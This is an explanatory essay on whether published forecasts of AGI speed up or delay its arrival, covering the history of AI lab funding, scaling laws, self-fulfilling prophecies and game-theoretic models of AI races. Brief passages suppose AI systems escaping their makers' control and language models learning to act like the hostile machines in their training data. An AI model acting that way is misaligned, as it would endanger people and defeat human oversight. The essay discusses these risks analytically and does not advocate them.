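# Do Forecasts of AGI Affect When It Arrives?

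## What does it mean to say that forecasts of AGI affect when it arrives?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies, researchers and professional forecasters publish predictions of when it will arrive. People in the field usually call such a prediction a timeline, whether it is a single date or a probability distribution over many dates. Some timelines concern another event, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that progress keeps accelerating. The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in the mid-1960s, and it gives the looser phrase "technological singularity" a concrete meaning. Either event could happen without the other. AGI could arrive and then improve at an ordinary pace, or AI systems could take over AI research before they can do a lawyer's job.

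People who fund, build and regulate AI read AGI forecasts. An investor who expects AGI in five years may pay for more data centres than one who expects it in thirty, and a legislator who also expects it in five years may start drafting limits. Either reaction could change the date the forecaster was trying to predict.

Published dates lay far apart in late 2026, and the best-known ones concerned different milestones. The most distant come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an April and May survey that asked when most of the Institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave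 an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI that depend on stated capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy research organisation RAND, puts estimates of that kind at about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. The nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written in November by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), says a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. At that milestone, a company would rather keep only its automated researchers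 than only the best human ones working without AI. The update gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028.

Different definitions explain part of this gap. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But forecasters also have real disagreements. A forecaster who gave the Forecasting Research Institute both of the median expert's answers, along with that expert's 25% mark of 2039, would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only 20%. The AI Futures Project gives a comparably demanding milestone more than a 20% chance of arriving by a date over a decade earlier.

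Recent progress somewhat favours the nearer dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had too. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. But 18 months of intermediate results are a weak test of an AGI date. Company leaders are also unusual forecasters because they control the budgets, so a chief executive's prediction of what AI will do next year is partly a plan.

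### Effort, expectation and publication

People who say that forecasts of AGI affect its arrival often run together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that the date AGI arrives depends on research effort and computing power. Almost everyone accepts some form of this, and Lifland and colleagues build it into their forecast when they assume that nobody deliberately slows down. People disagree about how strong the dependence is. Sarma and colleagues describe computing power as necessary but insufficient for capability. If the remaining obstacle is an idea that nobody has had, a larger budget brings the date forward less than it would if the obstacle were a shortage of chips.

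The second claim is that effort and computing power depend in turn on what people expect. Someone has to pay for a data centre before it earns anything, so the decision to build depends on a belief about the future. But an executive can form that belief without a forecast, from the company's own test results, from sales, or from using the latest model.

The third claim is that published forecasts change expectations more than the evidence they report would on its own. The AI Futures Project's November forecast shows how hard this effect is to isolate. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason for their shift to 2027 was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. An investor who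 reads METR's report and puts more money into AI is reacting to the evidence. The forecast has an effect of its own only if it leads that investor to put in even more, or influences another investor who would never have read METR's report. Measuring that effect means comparing the world with one that has the same METR report but no forecast.

A forecast might add something in several ways. Turning a rate of progress into a date takes a model, which most readers haven't built and don't want to build. Some readers defer to forecasters with a good record. Readers can also infer from a widely read date what other readers are likely to believe, which matters whenever the benefit of acting depends on who else acts. For example, an engineer may join a start-up because investors seem about to fund the field, whether or not the engineer believes the date.

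Forecasts affect when AGI arrives if the arrival date depends on how much effort goes into building AGI, that effort depends on when people expect AGI, and those expectations depend on published forecasts. If only the first of these claims is true, a model of AGI's arrival must include effort but can leave out beliefs. If the second is also true, the model must include expectations, but it could compute them from progress so far, even if nobody published a forecast. The model needs to include forecasts themselves only if the third is true. Evidence that spending on AI rose as people came to expect AGI therefore supports the second claim but doesn't show whether the third is true.

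### The chain of sensitivities

The three claims form a chain, which is easier to judge as a product. Let *F* be the forecast date, *B* the date that decision-makers believe, *R* the resources they commit, and *T* the date on which AGI arrives. For small changes,

*dT/dF = (dB/dF) × (dR/dB) × (dT/dR)*

The first factor is how much beliefs about the arrival date change with the forecast, the second is how much resources change with those beliefs, and the third is how much the actual date changes with resources. In the simplest case, the first factor is positive and the other two are negative, because people spend less when they expect AGI later, and more spending makes it arrive earlier. The product is then positive, so an earlier forecast brings an earlier AGI.

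Suppose a respected group moves its forecast for the arrival of AGI five years earlier. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Case | Shift in belief per year of forecast | Extra spending per year of belief | Time saved per 1% of extra spending | AGI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links strong | 0.5 years | 10% | 0.1 years | 2.5 years |
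| Readers had already made up their minds | 0.02 years | 10% | 0.1 years | about 5 weeks |
| Spenders cannot get more chips or staff | 0.5 years | 0.5% | 0.1 years | about 6 weeks |
| Money buys little time | 0.5 years | 10% | 0.01 years | 3 months |

In the top row, belief shifts by two and a half years, spending rises by 25%, and AGI arrives two and a half years sooner. Weakening any one link cuts the effect on AGI's arrival to three months or less, even if the other two stay strong. So anyone who argues for a large effect has to defend all three links.

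Forecasts probably affect different groups of readers in different ways. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity figures, are proprietary to the companies. The head of a leading AI company may therefore learn little from a public forecast, while a pension fund manager or a senator may learn a good deal. The total effect on when AGI arrives is the sum of the effects through each group, which can push in opposite directions. If investors' reactions bring AGI forward by six months while officials' reactions delay it by five, AGI arrives only one month earlier, and an observer who looks only at the date will miss two large influences.

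Computing infrastructure takes a long time to procure and build, as Sarma and colleagues note, so a forecast published in November 2026 can do little to increase the supply of finished data centres in 2027. A decision to stop a training run, however, takes effect at once. If AGI is forecast to arrive very soon, the short time left should weaken the ways in which the forecast speeds AI up more than the ways in which it slows AI down, although money can still move existing chips and staff from one project to another.

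### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The idea that a prediction can affect what it predicts is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) illustrated it with an invented bank that is solvent in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the week the bank has failed. The bank's stability had depended on a shared belief in its promises, so losing that belief was enough to ruin it. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit.

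Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In a footnote, he described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the predicted event fails to happen. He referred readers to his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action for the general statement. A suicidal prophecy is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. An epidemiologist's grim projection can become one when it persuades people to stay at home.

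Merton's definition suits a bank, which either fails or survives, better than it suits a date, which can move part of the way toward a forecast. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast of 2030 brings it forward to 2037. The forecast is still wrong by seven years, but it has moved the date by three. Looser definitions cover such cases by calling a forecast self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes that outcome less likely.

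A self-fulfilling or self-defeating forecast can either speed up AGI or delay it. If funders wait because of a forecast of 2050, and AGI slips from 2040 to 2043, the forecast is self-fulfilling and has caused a delay. If governments halt the work out of fear because of a forecast of 2030, that forecast has also caused a delay, but it is self-defeating. Lifland and colleagues hope for something like the second case. In the post that predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Strictly, a pause would not refute their forecast, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Whether an unconditional forecast can account for its own influence and still be correct is a separate mathematical question.

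Merton also warned of a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. Forecasts of AGI carry the same danger, since an early arrival would seem to vindicate whoever had predicted it, whether they had foreseen it or helped cause it. Merton knew that the bank in his example had been sound because the example was fictional, but nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without forecasts.

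Later writers have renamed the idea many times. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, connects it with the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and with "Barnesian performativity", a term from the sociology of economics. Three of the names in circulation overlap without being quite the same:

- Reflexivity is the broadest: beliefs about a system change the system, and the changed system then changes the beliefs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, use it for the loop in which a platform's predictions alter how people act and the results then update the platform. They treat this as a risk that needs governing.
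- Performativity concerns theories and models in use. If enough traders price options with the same formula, market prices may move towards the formula.
- Hyperstition, a coinage from the circle of the philosopher Nick Land in the 1990s, means a fiction or idea that makes itself real as it circulates. Nobody has to take it for a prediction.

In discussions of AI, "hyperstition" often refers to a different worry. Human writing includes many stories and warnings about hostile machines, and some people fear that language models trained on it will learn to act like those machines. This influence would come through training data rather than the beliefs of investors or officials, and it could change how models behave without changing when AGI arrives.

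### What RAND's statement rests on

Sarma and colleagues explicitly endorse the reflexive view of AGI forecasts, calling them "inputs into a complex system that responds to expectations". They argue that optimistic forecasts can speed up development by bringing in money and talented people and by making regulation seem urgent. Pessimistic ones, in their view, can slow it down by putting off investors or making people complacent. They add that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation.

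The weight this hypothesis deserves depends on its sources, especially because Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of their text, with human researchers directing, fact-checking and revising. Their passage on reflexivity cites a 1994 roadmap from the Semiconductor Industry Association and a 2004 dissertation that quotes Gordon Moore. Both concern Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, rather than AI. The sentences on funding, talent and complacency have no citations. RAND's name lends the hypothesis credibility, but the passage contains no measurement of any link in the chain for AGI.

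Sarma and colleagues list regulatory urgency among the things that may accelerate development, but a regulator who feels urgency about AGI could just as well impose limits. They allow for something like this later, when they say that forecasts may provoke regulation that alters the trajectory of development in unintended ways.

If optimistic forecasts drive funding, some capital investment is a result of earlier forecasts, and a forecaster who cites it in support of a near date counts the same opinion twice. That would make investment a less reliable signal of where timelines are heading than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They rate it as highly robust because it reflects the bets of people with money at stake.

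## Have forecasts of AGI drawn money and people into building it?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all raised their first money before they had anything to sell, so their founders and backers must have acted on some belief about the future. Blog posts, interviews and emails from a lawsuit give a fair idea of what they believed. It is harder to tell whether those beliefs came from published forecasts, and whether they would have built or funded AI without them.

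### DeepMind

Shane Legg had been predicting AGI for about ten years when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a year-end blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the expected value, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He thought that supercomputers were growing fast enough for computing power to stop being the main obstacle, and that neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. He thought the hard part was finding an algorithm to do what the cortex does, and guessed that this would take up to ten years. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

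Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power to machines that match people. If Legg remembers this correctly, a published forecast helped lead him to found an AI company. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), notes that people still cite Kurzweil as a key influence on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Kurzweil has had this influence without a perfect record. He expected the American economy to grow by more than 3.5% a year from about 2002, but by FAI's count it did so only in 2004 and 2021.

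Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, needed less persuading. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says he was obsessed with AI in his teens. But he lacked money, and in 2010 he and Legg went to look for it at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on the blog Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and Yudkowsky introduced both founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Thiel paid about $2 million for half the company. Mallaby says the founders had no alternative, because nobody else was willing to fund an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

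Thiel was already one of the few rich people who took AGI seriously, having helped to start the Summit with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky four years earlier. The conference brought him together with two people who wanted to build it. They were all there because they expected AGI, but the particular date in Legg's forecast may have made little difference to the investment.

Later events support that reading. Legg left his forecast unchanged at the end of 2011, but by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, on the forum LessWrong, reports that he stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and Mallaby recalls Thiel's partners asking where the product was. Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy programmer who had long worried about AGI, invested in the second and third funding rounds, but he noted in a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and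 Peter Thiel* that his fund ended up with only about 1% of the company. In early 2014 the founders sold DeepMind to Google for about $658 million, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Belief in AGI had raised the first few million dollars, but not enough to keep the company independent.

Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably have started later or stayed small for longer, but deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would have advanced anyway. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto produced the image-recognition result that convinced much of the field that deep learning worked, and Google already had its own deep-learning team. DeepMind may have affected the pace of AI most clearly by provoking a rival.

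### OpenAI

Musk had invested in DeepMind and, by Mallaby's account, became keen to build AI himself after a conversation with Hassabis. Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that his AI could build a rocket and follow people there. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it instead.

Emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how it began as a rival to Google. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later, in an email that The Decoder has reproduced, he described the mission as creating the first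 general AI and using it to empower individuals, and Musk agreed to everything.

Altman's proposal gave no date for AGI. It relied on a forecast that AGI was inevitable and a judgement that Google was ahead. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have accepted both, though they would have had less reason to hurry.

In February 2016, after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to his co-founders that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind", by which he presumably meant AGI, might not pass 50% within two to three years but would likely pass 10%. He concluded that OpenAI should redouble its efforts to hire the best people. Two days later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked him how much to offer new recruits, and Musk told him to go higher. This is the most direct link in these emails between a forecast of AGI and a decision to spend. But the forecast was private and Musk's own, and the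 same exchange shows that he was also motivated by dread of losing to DeepMind.

Most of the recruits would have worked on AI anyway, so at first OpenAI mainly moved researchers from one employer to another. Technology companies were already competing hard for these people. Brockman noted that one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and that another had an offer there of about $1.25 million.

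It may have made more difference to when the public got a capable chatbot. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022, after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. So a mistaken forecast about a competitor, not AGI, seems to have brought forward the launch that did most to start the present race. Hassabis told Mallaby that it was war. But Anthropic had already built its chatbot and Google had comparable language models, so another company would probably have released one within a year or two.

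### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and could one day earn a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Yudkowsky had spent two decades arguing that AGI was likely to be a catastrophe. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling, and reports that Yudkowsky had cried alone at night after OpenAI was founded.

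Part of Altman's claim holds up regardless of his mood when he made it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. It also reports that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, but the evidence for that is mainly Altman's own word, given years later about a prominent critic. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, because other people wrote the algorithms and paid for the computers.

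Warnings about AGI can draw people into building it, because anyone who argues that AGI could end the world also argues that it is possible and that whoever builds it will hold enormous power. An ambitious reader can accept those claims and reject the advice to stay away, or decide that the danger is a reason to build AGI before someone less careful does. Altman and Musk presented OpenAI in much this way. Both had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI.

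### Anthropic

Anthropic began with a similar argument inside OpenAI. Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded the company with a group of colleagues in 2021. He has since said the group believed that models would keep improving as they got more computing power, with no obvious end, and that somebody also had to work on making them safe.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the investment by another early investor, Macroscopic Ventures, as a practical form of successful AI forecasting. Some early funders had therefore thought about AGI for years and did not need to see a product before investing.

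Amodei and his colleagues were already building large models, and would almost certainly have continued at OpenAI or elsewhere. By leaving OpenAI, they created another competitor for chips and staff. Rumours of a launch by this competitor apparently led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner.

Alexander's post also describes a published forecast that clearly led to a job. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year prediction of AI progress that turned out to be unusually accurate, and a year later OpenAI hired him. But he joined the policy team, so there is little reason to think he sped up the development of its models. The job also limited what he could say in public, and the promised sequel, *AI 2027*, appeared only after he had left and founded the AI Futures Project.

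### How scaling laws justify spending

The prediction that Anthropic's founders shared came with a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they increased computing power, and enlarged the model and its training data to suit, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

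*L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *C₀* is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^–0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. A thousandfold increase cuts it by 29%. Models acquired new abilities as the loss fell, and the curve continued over several orders of magnitude of computing power. Four of the ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

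A company can use such a curve to decide whether to spend heavily on a model before the model earns any revenue. Its researchers train a series of small models, fit the curve to their results, and use it to predict how well a much larger model will perform. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. An executive who has seen such a result can ask for a hundred million dollars with some confidence that the money will buy a better model, which is unusual in research.

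A scaling law predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of computing power. It doesn't predict whether customers will pay for the better model, which loss would amount to AGI, or when a model will reach it. Turning a scaling law into a timeline requires an assumption about how fast companies will buy more computing power. If investors provide the money because they believe a timeline, they help make that assumption true. Their beliefs don't affect whether the scaling law itself holds.

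Researchers also revise these curves. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters (adjustable numbers) of the earlier Gopher and performed better with the same amount of training computation. So a forecast that leads a company to spend money can also misdirect that spending.

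Before scaling was shown to work, OpenAI believed in it more than DeepMind did. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while because of it. Both companies were trying to build AGI and knew much of the same research, but they used their computing power differently because they disagreed about what would work. This is good evidence that expectations direct resources, but the expectation here was about methods and came largely from the laboratories' own experiments.

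### Did products bring the money?

The sums are now far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is current sales scaled up to a full year, grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. It had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times, and in late September Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, and Bloomberg reported in September that it was seeking new funding at a valuation of about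 $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was already valued at $60 billion in April 2025, according to Alexander.

Investors might be responding mostly to those sales rather than to predictions of AGI. If so, large commitments should come after products, but the record from before ChatGPT seems at first not to fit that pattern well.

| Date | Commitment | What the company was selling |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel puts about $2 million into DeepMind | Nothing |
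| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for about $658 million | Nothing |
| 2015 | Musk and others pledge $1 billion to OpenAI | Nothing |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | Nothing |
| 2021 | Tallinn leads a $124 million round for Anthropic | Nothing |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces billions more for OpenAI | ChatGPT, two months old, and access to its models |

None of the first five commitments can have been a response to the recipient's revenue, but they weren't necessarily all responses to forecasts of AGI. Google and Microsoft had large businesses that better AI could improve or threaten. In a June 2019 email made public in an antitrust case, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his superiors that he was very worried about how far ahead Google was in machine learning, citing Gmail's autocomplete as one example. Musk and his fellow donors did act on beliefs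 about AGI, but OpenAI says that the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, far short of the $1 billion they had announced.

Before ChatGPT, belief in AGI seems to have drawn hundreds of millions of dollars to labs without a product, or a few billion counting everything that Google and Microsoft spent. The four large companies now plan to invest that much every few days.

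Their spending didn't jump as soon as ChatGPT appeared. According to their annual reports, the four invested roughly $150 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, though 2023 was full of talk about AGI. The steep rise began in 2024, when cloud providers were struggling to meet demand for AI computing. This fits the sales explanation slightly better. The evidence is weak, because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses in 2023, which hid some of the growth elsewhere, and because it takes a year or more to get chips and put up buildings.

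Current sales can't explain all of the spending either. The planned $725 billion is about seven times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, using the August figure for OpenAI. The four companies also use data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but they are clearly building for revenue that doesn't exist yet. They must be relying on some forecast, though it could simply be a forecast of sales. Anyone who expects sales to keep growing as they did from $6 billion to $20 billion to $40 billion will want more data centres, even with no opinion about AGI.

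Most of the money since ChatGPT would probably have come without any published AGI timeline. Timelines had more influence earlier, when very few people would fund this work and a laboratory's existence could depend on a few million dollars. DeepMind and OpenAI then made the discoveries and products that attracted everyone else. If the early believers brought those advances forward by a year, they affected the arrival of AGI far more than the amount they invested would suggest. The year is a guess, and it could be a few months given how close Google and others were to similar advances.

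### Forecasters with something to sell

The heads of AI companies raise money from people who listen to their forecasts. Forecasting an earlier date for AGI makes their companies' shares look more valuable and helps them hire engineers who want to be there when it arrives. When Anthropic was seeking billions of dollars in 2023, it predicted in a pitch to investors, obtained by TechCrunch, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believed this had a reason to invest immediately.

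Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that AI agents might join the workforce that year. He had also said that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which could mean eight years or more. Fortune (2025) reports that rumours then spread that OpenAI had already made the breakthrough in secret. Altman told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, and said that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. A chief executive can also have reason to lower expectations, because customers who expect too much will be disappointed by the next product.

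A commercial interest doesn't show that a forecast is insincere. Legg published his dates before DeepMind existed and has hardly moved them since, so they probably didn't begin as a way to promote the company. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds of an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and expects AI that covers the whole range of human cognition three to six years later. Hassabis expects people to look back on the present as the "foothills of the singularity", according to Stanford GSB (2026), but in the same conversation he worried about a race to the bottom between laboratories and asked for regulation, neither of which would obviously attract investors. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

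Independent forecasters can also have a stake. Jonas Vollmer, whom Alexander lists as a member of the AI Futures Project, worked at Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible, started an investment fund based on that view. Investors usually know about such interests and can give these forecasts less weight, so the forecasts change their beliefs less and attract less money.

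## Do forecasts of AGI make governments race for it?

A forecast of AGI that makes investors hope for profit may make a government afraid that a hostile country will get AGI first. If officials in Washington expect AGI within three years and think that whoever builds it will dominate everyone else, even slow Chinese progress starts to look intolerable. Officials in Beijing who read the same forecast can reason the same way about American progress, and each side then speeds up because it expects the other to.

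This reasoning applies only if a government expects AGI to be both near and decisive. A government has no reason to hurry if it expects AGI in 2060. If it expects AGI in 2028 but thinks the benefits will spread slowly through every economy, it can accept coming second.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a numerical example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose the American government thinks that building superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, carries a 10% chance of losing control and endangering humanity. It also thinks that if America holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers that as bad as losing control itself, because China would then either lose control or have America at its mercy. The 10% risk is smaller, so America builds. If the government put China's chance at 5%, it would hold back. A forecast of Chinese progress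 could therefore reverse an American decision without changing anyone's opinion of how safe the technology is.

### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. In the model, *n* teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains as the speed at which the team's talent and money would let it build AI without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c − s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

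A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, the teams' capabilities tend to differ so much that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, but when *μ* is small, taking risks matters more than capability.

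Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival instead of losing to one is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

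*s × e / μ = 1 / n*, which gives *s = μ / (e × n)*

A result above 1 means full safety. More teams or more enmity mean less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s = c / (en − e + 1)*, again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take bigger risks to compensate. The most capable team still wins, so disaster is likely mainly when every team is weak.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, *Δ*. The leader chooses *s = Δ / e*, because any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and overtake. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

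| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two fully hostile teams take every precaution if they know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, but if they can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42%. This is because a leader who sees a rival just behind can take almost no precautions without losing the lead, while a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to choose its level of caution for the average case.

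More information can sometimes make a race safer. With two fully hostile teams, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions in a quarter of races, and it can do so safely only because it knows the size of its lead. When skill counts for less and enmity is low, disaster can also be less likely if every team knows everything than if each knows only about itself. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second.

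Forecasts can affect several quantities in the model, although it contains no dates. A forecast that AGI will be decisive raises *e*, and a forecast that AGI is feasible may bring in more teams. Armstrong and colleagues also say that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. A credible timeline reduces that ignorance. A scenario like *AI 2027*, in which a Chinese company trails an American one by months, also gives an estimate of *Δ*.

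Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster, not the date of AGI. In their model, skipping precautions is the only way to finish sooner, so the time saved can't exceed the time those precautions would have taken. They leave out the extra money a frightened government might spend.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models distance from the goal as the number of development steps that remain, *W*. Careful developers spend more and move more slowly. When *W* is small, the prize for finishing first outweighs the ordinary profits along the way, and developers who ignore safety tend to win. The model takes *W* as given, but real governments have only forecasts of it. A government that wrongly believes *W* is small could start ignoring safety decades before *W* is actually small.

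### Does a state have to race?

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

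Suppose one state believes the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers a state needs only a little trust in the other, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. But if racing while the other held back scored 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at any *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

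The disagreement is mostly about whether a country would benefit from winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence could defeat any army, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was complete. A system that powerful would also threaten America if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overrule Congress and the courts. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts all of its premises, but it is less convincing to a government that believes forecasts of military dominance and dismisses forecasts of losing control. Such a government may well decide to race.

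*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, players race no matter how large the possible disaster is, because a player who waits gives up the prize and would still be hit by a disaster that another player caused. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the rival's conduct as fixed, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

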